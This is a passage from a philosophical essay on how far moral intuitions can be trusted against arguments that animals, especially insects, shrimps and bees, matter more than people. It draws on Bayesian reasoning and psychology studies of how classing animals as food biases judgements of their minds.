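- If the premises are all true, insects come before people. Insects don't come before people. So at least one premise is false.

Logic alone can't settle whether we should accept a valid argument's conclusion or reject it along with at least one premise. We have to ask whether we have more reason to believe all the premises together or to deny the conclusion. Someone who finds each premise plausible may still deny the conclusion, since the chance that all the premises are true can be low.

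Mathematicians once faced a similar choice, when a premise that seemed obvious led to a contradiction. The premise was that any condition defines a set, such as the set of all red things. But the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to be a member of itself if it wasn't, and not be one if it was. Huemer uses this example to show that an intuition can be false, and he points out that mathematicians found the error by working out what followed from the premise, and wouldn't have found it just by reflecting on it further. The premise that suffering always adds up could be false in the same way, however obvious it looks. However, it leads to the conclusion that insects should take priority, which could be true, whereas a contradiction can't be.

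The comparison with Moore is also imperfect, because people have given up many moral judgements that once seemed certain to them, while nobody has had to give up the belief that pencils exist. Holding a moral intuition fixed whatever the argument against it is therefore risky.

John Rawls described a less rigid method called reflective equilibrium, in which we compare our principles with our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever we have less reason to keep, until they fit together. Someone who believes we should always save the greatest number may drop that principle on realising it would let a surgeon kill one patient to supply organs to five others. Someone who sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters may change his mind because he already believes it is wrong to cause agony for convenience. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* accepts that we can't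 do philosophy without intuitions, even though biases heavily influence them. It proposes a wider version of the method as a check on bias.

### The odds

How much an absurd conclusion should lower our confidence in an argument depends on how often sound arguments also seem to have absurd conclusions. Suppose a donor thinks an argument is four times as likely to be sound as unsound, which gives it an 80% chance of being sound. Then she sees the conclusion and finds it absurd. If 90% of unsound arguments on this subject would strike her that way, but only 9% of sound ones, her reaction is ten times likelier if the argument is unsound. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 10, and the chance that it is sound is:

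4 ÷ (4 + 10) ≈ 29%

But suppose 60% of the sound arguments would also seem absurd to her. Her reaction is then only 1.5 times as likely if the argument is unsound as if it is sound, so the chance that it is sound is still about 73%.

| How many times likelier the reaction is if the argument is unsound | Chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |
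| 100 | 4% |

Sebo in effect puts the factor near 1, since he thinks our biases would make the conclusion seem wrong even if it were right. Moore would have put it very high for pencils. We can't measure it for insects, because we have no set of arguments about them that we already know to be sound or unsound.

Even if the donor's reaction is ten times as likely when the argument is unsound, it may not change what she should do. Suppose that stunning shrimps does 1,000 times as much good as bed nets if the argument is sound and no good otherwise, and that a child's life is worth the same either way. If she is 80% confident in the argument, stunning does 800 times as much good on average. If her reaction lowers her confidence to 29%, it still does about 290 times as much. For the nets to come out ahead, her reaction would have to be about 4,000 times as likely if the argument was unsound.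 An intuition that merely makes her doubt the other premises is therefore rarely enough if she keeps maximising expected value. It has to give her reason to reject maximising expected value itself, or adding up small sufferings, and she must then stop using the rejected premise in the calculation.

### A worked example with chickens

Sempere (2023), in *A Bayesian Adjustment to Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, tried a calculation of this kind on the estimate that a chicken's welfare range is 0.332 of a human's. He started with a 40% chance that he didn't care about chickens' suffering at all, and a 60% chance that he cared about a chicken between about 1/5,000 and 1/100 as much as about a person. On average, a chicken counted for 0.00172 of a person.

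He also gave a 50% chance that the research had gone wrong, in which case it could have produced any number from 0 to 1. If it had gone right, its result should be within a factor of ten of the true value. After he accounted for the estimate of 0.332, his average rose only to 0.00196, but the chance that the research had gone wrong rose to 99.5%.

His initial credences explain nearly all of this. The estimate could be right only if the true value was at least 0.033, and he had given values that high almost no credence. If he had spread a tenth of his initial credence evenly between 0 and 1, the same rules would have raised the chance of an error to about 90% and his average from about 0.05 to just under 0.1. That average is nearly fifty times the final figure he reached from the same study.

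Sempere says not to take the result literally. He treated a welfare range as the rate at which he would trade chickens against people, and he used one number where the project gave a wide range. By "wrong" he meant that the estimate failed to describe his own values. He may well be right about that, but how much he cares about chickens isn't evidence of how much a chicken can feel. Someone who started out almost certain that foreigners hardly matter could use the same method to dismiss any study of their suffering.

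### Which premise takes the blame

If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too, but the intuition doesn't show which. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, one with a 95% chance of being true and the other with an 84% chance. Suppose also that the conclusion seems absurd, and that this is ten times likelier if at least one premise is false than if both are true. The chance that the first premise is true then falls from 95% to 82%, and the chance that the second is true falls from 84% to 43%, so the intuition counts mostly against the premise we were already less sure of.

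People who find a conclusion absurd can still disagree about which premise to reject. Many readers rejected the argument against eating honey. Some blamed the welfare ranges and said we should count neurons instead, while others blamed utilitarianism. *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* mainly disputed the premise that farmed bees have bad lives.

In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer supposes that the Moral Weight Project had found that chickens and humans can have equally intense feelings. Combined with utilitarianism, this finding would probably imply that we should move a great deal of money from people to animals. Many people would find that unbelievable and might conclude that the research was mistaken. Fischer thinks they would be wrong to blame the research, because the finding has no practical implications until we add a moral theory.

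Fischer thinks that if we have to blame something, it should be utilitarianism. That theory judges acts only by the total welfare in their outcomes, counting everyone's welfare equally, so animals can outweigh humans by sheer number even if each feels much less than we do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's example supports him, since insects came first in it with only a millionth of the human capacity. Fischer doesn't claim that utilitarianism is false, and thinks it may still be the best theory available.

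One could object that utilitarianism is well supported and the estimates for chickens are not, so we should reject the estimates. Fischer replies that this may be circular. Part of the support for utilitarianism is that it fits ordinary judgements about right and wrong. If it fits them only on the assumption that animals feel much less than we do, we can't use that support to show that animals feel less. He concedes that this reply doesn't affect people who accept utilitarianism for other reasons, such as their views about what rationality requires.

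He also doesn't think it is obvious that animals have narrower welfare ranges than humans. Some theories of welfare imply that a chicken can do as well as a human, though nobody designed them to have that result. Some of these measure how well a creature is doing by the standards of its own species, so a thriving chicken does as well as a thriving human. Others measure the share of a creature's desires that it satisfies, and a chicken could satisfy all of its few desires.

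Fischer argues that equal ranges shouldn't surprise us even if hedonism is true. If pleasure and pain help animals choose between options, the range might depend on how many options they can keep in mind, and for humans that number may be as low as four. If pain teaches animals to avoid danger, chickens might need stronger pain than we do because they can't reason about the future. He offers these as reasons not to dismiss the result, not as evidence for it.

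His other reply is that moral discomfort can't refute an empirical claim. It would be perverse to deny that people are dying of preventable diseases because accepting it would give us demanding duties to help them. He seems right. Suppose someone argues that ants must feel very little because we plainly shouldn't sacrifice a person for ten million of them. That judgement is no evidence about ants if it holds however much they feel, and if it holds because they feel very little, the argument assumes its conclusion.

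A strange result can still be a good reason to check the method, as when bees came out with a wider welfare range than salmon. But the reason to revise the salmon figure was its odd starting point, not the strangeness of the result.

*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* asks whether Rethink Priorities itself was unwilling to accept estimates that favoured nematodes and microbes. Fischer refuses to apply the project's models to such simple creatures. This is consistent with his advice if he would have drawn the line there before seeing any results, for instance because there is so little evidence that these creatures are sentient, but not if he drew it because the results were hard to accept.

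### Whether demoting humanity refutes a principle

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that certain principles would demote humanity. One of them is tempted to accept the demotion, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies it. They say that readers who take it as given that the conclusion is absurd can infer that something is wrong with the principles.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also give reasons to distrust that fixed point. Our moral faculties developed through evolution, upbringing and social life. Intuitions that help us throw rocks don't help us understand photons at the edge of a black hole, and our moral intuitions may be just as unreliable about ants and microbes. Sebo likewise calls our moral faculties "outdated", yet he finds it plausible that he needn't devote his life to the microbes in his body. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong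 find the basis for this exception unclear. If Sebo's sense of what is reasonable can excuse him from serving microbes, other people might use theirs to excuse themselves from serving ants.

Birch also relies on intuition to decide which moral views policymakers should take seriously. He would exclude any view that leaves us free to choose between a dog and the bacteria that live on it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what in his principles would rule out a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its numbers, probability of sentience and degree of sentience. On their figures, such a panel would have about a hundred members representing insects for every one representing humans. Most people would find that absurd, but their reaction alone doesn't give Birch a principle that excludes it.

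To remove human bias, they imagine a visitor from space who knows our science and our range of ethical views and has to balance the interests of everything on Earth that might be sentient. They tell the visitor to err on the side of avoiding harm, and they doubt it would give humans as much priority as a human panel would. The visitor has no stake in the result, which removes one reason to distrust its verdict. But if its ethical views range as widely as ours, it must still decide whether equal pains count equally and whether they can be added together.

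Principles of very different kinds threaten the view that humans come first, including principles based on rationality rather than feeling. Someone who is sure of that view has to reject or qualify all of them, and should be able to give a reason beyond the fact that humans are our species.

Wrongly putting humans first could also be terrible. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if the interests of fish and insects outweigh ours, advising people to prioritise themselves a little less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. The comparison doesn't show that those interests do outweigh ours, and they don't endorse that conclusion. They say that choosing between the principles and humanity's priority will take further argument.

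### Seven bees and a person

Readers of *Don't Eat Honey* had a similar argument on the forum LessWrong in 2025 about the estimate that bees suffer on average about 15% as intensely as humans. If that estimate is right, seven bees in pain could matter more than one person in pain.

One commenter thought the figure was so many orders of magnitude from anything reasonable that nobody who believed it could have thought about it sensibly. The commenter said this after reading Rethink Priorities' report and arguing about it for many hours. The commenter objected to a chain of steps: assuming a hedonistic form of utilitarianism, estimating feelings mostly from behaviour, keeping an extreme result when reasonable adjustments were available, and then telling people to give up honey. Checking what a belief implies we should do is a "saving throw", a last chance to catch a mistake in a chain whose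 steps each look acceptable but lead to a ridiculous conclusion.

A second commenter was surprised by this confidence, because what makes suffering bad might be fairly simple and present in bees about as much as in us. The commenter hadn't noticed more complex thoughts making suffering much worse, and roughly guessed that a bee's suffering matters about 1% as much as a human's. The commenter added that a bad argument for 15% wouldn't make the figure absurd, because people could reach it in another way.

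The first commenter replied that deep uncertainty doesn't make every confident claim reasonable. A random number generator might produce any number, but it would be a mistake to be confident that it will produce a particular one. The commenter would listen to an argument that seven bees might matter more than a person, but would keep away from anyone who confidently based important decisions on it.

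Another reader asked about a person who dies of an allergic reaction after being stung by two dozen bees. If the bees die too, and each of their deaths is 15% as bad as the person's, then together their deaths are 3.6 times as bad as the person's. Someone sympathetic to the higher figures answered that pain and death are bad for different reasons. A death is worse when it ends plans and relationships, which may have little effect on how bad a pain is. One could think that cutting off a bee's limb without anaesthetic is as bad as doing the same to a human, and still think the human's death is far worse than the bee's. The intuition that the person's death is worse than the bees' deaths is strong, but it is evidence about how bad death is rather than how bad pain is.

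One of the first two commenters denied that we can be confident the figure is as high as 15%, and the other denied that we can be confident it is far lower. Both could be right, since Rethink Priorities' range for bees runs from 0 to 46%. But a wide range tends to have a high average. If human pain is the unit, a 10% chance that a bee's pain is as bad as ours makes the average at least 10%. For the average to be below 0.1%, we would have to be more than 99.9% sure that a bee's pain isn't as bad as ours.

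The first commenter also replied to this, saying that arguments of similar quality support thousands of other strange conclusions, and we can't give each of them a 10% chance. This is a good reply to anyone whose only argument is that we can't rule something out. It is less convincing here because equal intensity would follow from a specific hypothesis, for example that every animal's worst pain has to be strong enough to override everything else.

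So the check gives us a reason to distrust 15%, but doesn't give us a better figure. With the other figures in the original calculation unchanged, the second commenter's 1% would still make a kilogram of honey about 26 times worse than a kilogram of chicken. Changing the weight alone would reverse that ranking only if a bee's suffering mattered less than about 0.04% as much as a human's, and finding 15% absurd doesn't establish that the weight is that low.

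### The premises rest on intuitions too

The argument for insects itself relies on intuition, since people accept its premises largely because they seem true. We accept that equal pains count equally because it seems true of two people who have each stubbed a toe. We accept expected value partly because it seems obvious that the doctor should prescribe the safe drug. *Don't Eat Honey* supports its moral premise by pointing out that headaches are bad because they hurt, not because the people who have them are clever.

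Birch also begins with a case, that of Kate Bainbridge, who spent months on a breathing tube without sedation because her doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious. Nearly everyone who hears this thinks the doctors should have been more careful. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that ordinary expected-value reasoning supports the same conclusion, because sedation has few drawbacks and her suffering without it would have been great. The intuition about her case is therefore compatible with several principles, which may have different implications for ants.

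Someone who rejects all moral intuitions as products of evolution and upbringing must reject the intuition that a neighbour matters more than an ant colony, but also the intuition that equal pains count equally, which the argument for insects relies on. To keep that argument, they need a reason to trust intuitions about general principles more than intuitions about cases. Huemer argues for this preference because he thinks abstract intuitions are the least vulnerable to sceptical attack, and he expects this approach to lead to a morality very different from common sense.

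It is harder to say what to do when two intuitions conflict and we have no independent reason to trust either. One natural answer is to go with the stronger. The strong form of Huemer's view holds that all justification comes from appearances. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism (2026)* argues that this view can escape mutual defeat only by giving up that central claim, because it would have to rely on justified beliefs that don't ultimately rest on appearances.

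The argument about insects assumes that suffering adds up. It seems clear that two people in pain are worse than one, and that a hundred are worse than two. The argument extends this to 10<sup>19</sup> insects, a number that nobody can picture. If we can't trust our sense that a child matters more than all those insects because we have no feel for such numbers, we also can't claim to see directly that suffering still adds up at that scale. A defender can answer that we only need to judge one insect at a time, and that the last one's pain is no less bad because of all the others. That is also an intuition, but it doesn't require us to imagine 10<sup>19</sup> insects.

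## How far intuitions about animals can be trusted

When two intuitions conflict, it can help to find out what causes each one. People's judgement that pigs suffer may be worth something if it comes from spending time with pigs, but it is worth less if they would think pigs suffer less as soon as someone called them food. Psychologists have tested what influences such judgements, mostly with mammals. Their results count against some intuitions that put people first, but also show that people who care about animals make mistakes.

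### Judgements that nobody can check

Fischer calls an intuition calibrated if people have checked it against an independent standard. After a few hundred forecasts, for example, a weather forecaster can see whether it rained on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance of rain, and adjust. Our intuitions about how intensely a chicken can suffer are uncalibrated, because we never find out whether we guessed too high or too low.

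People can partly check some judgements about animals. A vet who thinks a limping dog is in pain can give it a painkiller and see whether it walks normally. She may learn to recognise pain in dogs this way, but she won't learn whether the dog's pain was as bad as a person's or only half as bad.

Fischer describes three ways these intuitions could go wrong. One is that people may mistake variety for intensity. We probably have feelings that chickens lack, such as those that come with friendship and romantic love. But grief for a friend isn't necessarily more intense at any given moment than the pain of a broken limb, and a welfare range depends only on the extremes.

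People may also treat a failure of imagination as evidence. Someone who can't imagine being a chicken may conclude that its pain must be very different from his, and then that it must be weaker. Neither conclusion follows. Fischer adds that excruciating pain overwhelms our other mental abilities, so we may be most like other animals when we are in agony.

The third source of error is what we eat, and here there are experiments.

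The lack of calibration affects both sides. Someone who feels sure that a hen's worst pain is as bad as his own has never checked that either, and no outcome has tested Fischer's policy of not positing a difference between species that we can't justify.

### What happens when an animal becomes food

Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, asked 80 Americans to read about Bennett's tree kangaroo, a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. One group read only general facts about it. A second also read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and eat the animals that die this way, and a fourth read that local people hunt and eat them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if harmed.

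The two groups that had read about meat gave lower ratings, by nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Ratings did not detectably differ by whether people hunted the animals or only collected them, or by whether storms killed them, so classing the animals as food seems to have mattered more than death or blame. The evidence about moral concern was weaker, because the food groups did not clearly think the animal less deserving of moral treatment, although people who thought it would suffer less also thought it deserved less. Each group had only about 20 people, and one of the printed test statistics for suffering doesn't match its p-value, so there is little reason to trust the exact size of the effect.

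Eating meat may also affect how people judge animals' moral status. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced the capacity to suffer that they attributed to the cow, but only indirectly.

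Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues ran three studies with Australian students for *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. They were less willing to eat the animals they rated higher. In the second, 66 meat-eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep. They read that one would move to another paddock and eat grass, while the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. They rated the one bound for the abattoir slightly lower.

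In the third study, 120 students wrote about how beef or lamb reaches the shops, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat and others an apple. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the animal's mind fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those who expected meat, and hardly changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 to 4.38).

### What has replicated

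*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two of these studies online with 959 meat-eaters. FORRT's *Don't Mind Meat?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication so far and counts it as a success.

| Result | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of an animal's perceived mind with willingness to eat it | −0.42 | −0.45 |
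| Correlation with feeling bad about eating it | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with thinking it wrong to eat it | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Effect of the abattoir on perceived mind (*d*) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

These correlations compare animals with one another. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead, the correlation between perceived mind and willingness to eat shrank to −0.06, so people who generally credit animals with rich minds are hardly less willing to eat them. The correlations also don't establish what causes what. People may refuse to eat dolphins because dolphins seem clever, and that would not be a bias.

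The abattoir result is better evidence of bias, but the effect is small. The *d* in the table is the average drop divided by how much the drop varied from person to person. In the replication, the average rating fell only from 4.81 to 4.66. In both versions people always rated the animal bound for the abattoir second, so they might have given lower ratings just because it came second. The third Australian study makes this somewhat less likely, because the students who expected an apple also rated two animals and barely changed their ratings. But the replication didn't include that study.

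A drop of 0.15 points can't explain why most people would put eight children before tens of thousands of shrimps. But it may understate the influence of eating habits. People already think of a cow or a lamb in a paddock as food, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder that it is food.

None of these studies directly replicates the tree kangaroo experiment, but in *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about an invented animal. A representative sample of 1,000 British meat-eaters read that people either kept the animal as a companion or ate it. They thought the companion would suffer more if harmed, with a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The tree kangaroo experiment found a much larger difference, even though comparing food with a wild animal should produce a smaller one than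 comparing food with a pet.

Nobody is sure why the effect occurs. The usual explanation is that people want to go on eating meat without feeling guilty. If so, the effect should be strongest in people who are most attached to meat. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports some evidence of this from two studies, although its overall measure of attachment made no significant difference in the first. *The 'me' in meat* tested the explanation with a procedure that affirms people's sense of themselves, which should leave them with less guilt to avoid, and reports no evidence that the procedure changed their beliefs about animals' minds. And the Americans who read about tree kangaroos had no guilt to avoid. The explanation matters less here than the effect, because neither people's guilt nor an animal's being classed as food is evidence of what the animal can feel.

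### Sympathy distorts memory too

Vegetarians and vegans rate pigs' minds more highly than meat-eaters do, but nobody knows the right rating, so this doesn't show who is mistaken. Leach and colleagues tested memory instead, because it can be checked against right answers. People read a mock scientific article about an animal. Eight of its findings suggested a sophisticated mind, such as using a stick to fish out food, and eight suggested the opposite, such as failing to recognise itself in a mirror. A few minutes later, they wrote down what they remembered. An unbiased reader should recall about as many findings of one kind as of the other.

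| Readers | Animal | Bias towards evidence of a mind (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat-eaters | Dogs | 0.24 |
| Meat-eaters | Pigs | None detected |
| Meat-eaters | Pigs living in a sanctuary | 0.43 |
| Meat-eaters | Pigs bound for slaughter | None detected |
| Vegetarians and vegans | Pigs bound for slaughter | 0.51 |
| Vegetarians and vegans | Dogs and pigs | 0.26 |

Meat-eaters were even-handed about the animals they eat but too generous to those that people look after. Vegetarians and vegans were too generous to both groups, and their recall was still biased a week later.

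These results undermine the idea that only people who eat animals have distorted views of them. An advocate who hears mixed evidence about crickets may well remember the half that supports the campaign. The results don't show that meat-eaters are right about pigs, because the article was written to be balanced, and someone can remember it accurately while badly underestimating real pigs.

Attachment to a cause could bias intuitions about animals in the same way as attachment to meat. Someone who has spent ten years on insect welfare would find it painful to learn that insects feel nothing, and someone who runs a malaria charity would not want to learn that shrimps matter more. Laing raised this worry about the Moral Weight Project. The suspicion is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested professional advocates.

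### What people say about animals' value

Adults usually put people before animals, but children do so less. Paruzel-Czachura, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, asked Polish adults and children aged 6 to 9 to choose between humans and either dogs or chimpanzees, in some dilemmas involving a runaway trolley and others involving a snack. The children were less inclined than the adults to favour the humans, as American children had been in earlier research. So we probably learn part of our preference for people as we grow up. That doesn't discredit the preference, since we also learn arithmetic. The study is also weak evidence of how children would treat shrimps, because the only animals in its dilemmas were dogs and chimpanzees.

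People also respond weakly to the number of animals at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

Perhaps these people were stating how much they would pay to support a good cause and ignoring the number of birds. If our reaction to tens of thousands of shrimps works like that, we would react in much the same way to tens of millions, so we can't use the reaction to judge how many would outweigh a child. Someone who thinks no number would be enough can accept this, but someone who thinks some number would be, and merely feels that this one is too small, has little reason to trust that feeling.

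People give animals' suffering a lot of weight when asked about principles. For *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France. About 93% said that public decisions should take animals' suffering into account directly, and most wanted it to count at least as much as an equal amount of human suffering. About 88% gave equal weight to equal suffering in a cow and a chicken, and 80% did so for captive and wild animals.

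Respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and most French people eat meat. The questions also stipulated equal amounts of suffering, so respondents did not have to judge how much a chicken can suffer. Still, the answers suggest that few people hold the hierarchical view when asked about it directly. Anyone who shares the majority's opinion and still thinks a person's burn matters far more than a chicken's must believe that the chicken feels much less. That belief is an uncalibrated guess, and labelling an animal as food can shift guesses of this kind.

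### What debunking achieves

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. The tree kangaroo experiment supports a simple one. Both sets of readers rated the same species, and whether people in Papua New Guinea eat it doesn't affect how much it can suffer. The food label therefore changed the ratings for a bad reason. The experiment doesn't show which readers were closer to the truth, and it is no evidence that the animals we eat feel a great deal.

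Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have used debunking arguments against moral intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas, and found more activity in regions linked to emotion when the harm was close and personal. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues that we evolved a strong reaction to violence at close quarters because our ancestors lived with it, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a switch until recently. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he would discount the reaction to pushing. He would keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, which he thinks is more likely to come from reason.

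Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans add no real support to this argument. It depends on the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant, which we can reach only by relying on another moral intuition. Berker adds that evolution presumably also shaped the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit only the intuition that closeness matters.

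Berker's reply has less force against the argument about tree kangaroos. That argument also needs a premise about what is irrelevant, but the premise is factual and hardly anyone would deny it. The reply has much more force against attempts to debunk our preference for people. Suppose this preference comes from loyalty to our own group. Some philosophers think that ties between people can be a source of moral standing. If they are right, this loyalty may be a response to something that matters, so anyone who calls it irrelevant is assuming that these philosophers are wrong.

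Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, thinks that feelings belong in moral reasoning but must be as open to correction as the rest of it. If we feel that a cat matters more than the animals we feed to her, we should check whether we are presenting a selfish wish as a moral judgment. Eckl mainly criticizes an argument that Fischer made in a debate with the philosopher Anja Jauernig. Fischer argues that giving animals equal consideration would have radical implications, that these implications are false, and that the principle is therefore false. He is practically certain, for example, that we should spend vastly more on healthcare for people than for animals.

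Fischer can consistently trust this intuition and distrust ours about chickens' pain, since the first is a judgement about what we ought to do and the second is a guess about a fact. Eckl objects that the Moorean reply works only if the opponent already shares the intuition, and an animal advocate needn't share this one. He makes a similar complaint about the view that it is wrong to take part in practices that animal suffering made possible, even when taking part causes no harm. Many advocates feel that this is right, but he thinks they need an argument for it.

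Eckl's standard is hard to meet. He admits there may be no intuitions of the kind Moore's argument needs, and the principle that equal pains count equally would fail that standard too.

### The premises of the argument for insects

Some of the same doubts apply to the claim that pain is bad whoever feels it. Evolution explains why we hate being in pain, but most of us would say we know pain is bad from having felt it. It takes a further step to conclude that the pain of strangers and hens is bad too. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that evolution is unlikely to have produced impartial concern, because sacrificing your own interests to help strangers doesn't spread your genes. A sceptic can answer that evolution produced concern for relatives, which people later extended to others by argument. But then we can judge the principle by that argument, which is fairly strong for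 pains that feel the same.

Sympathy doesn't explain this principle away. Vegetarians' memories show that caring about pigs can distort beliefs about pigs' abilities, but how much a given pain matters is a different question. In the French survey, support for weighing a cow and a chicken equally also extended far beyond the small group that avoids meat.

The claim that suffering adds up is less secure. It seems obvious for two people in pain, but the people who valued 200,000 birds at $88 did not act as if it held for large numbers. Espinosa and Treich also asked about a policy that would make the happiest animal slightly worse off and the least happy better off, while slightly increasing total happiness. Anyone who thinks a larger total is always better should have called this desirable, but only 38% did, and 49% called it neither desirable nor undesirable. Only 23.5% held all the principles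 that together lead to Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

A poor feel for numbers may explain the answers about the birds, but the policy question involved no large numbers. If most people don't feel that a larger total is better, defenders of the argument for insects need to argue for that premise rather than treat it as obvious.

### Which intuitions lose weight

Guesses about how intensely an animal can suffer lose the most credibility, whether they are low or high. Nothing corrects them, a label can shift them, and affection for an animal can distort the evidence behind them. How much of this applies to the smallest creatures is less clear, because the experiments that changed an animal's fate or label used mammals or an invented animal. Bastian and colleagues expect that people rarely feel conflicted about eating prawns. Hardly anyone eats nematodes, so eating habits can't be why we dismiss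 them. Our guesses about nematodes are still uncalibrated, but nobody has shown whether they are too low or too high.

Judgements about very large numbers also deserve less weight, at least for people who think numbers matter. The principle that equal pains count equally keeps most of its weight, and so does the judgement that a child's death is bad, which doesn't depend on any view about shrimps. Our preference for people deserves somewhat less weight if we can't give a reason for it, but neither brain scans nor surveys of children have shown it to be a mistake.

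The donor's intuition that eight children matter more than tens of thousands of shrimps probably mixes several of these judgements. She can try to separate them by supposing that a shrimp's pain in ice slurry is as intense as any she could feel. If she would then change her mind, she was relying on a guess about what shrimps feel. If she would still buy the bed nets, her intuition is a moral one, and the experiments on meat-eaters are no reason to abandon it.
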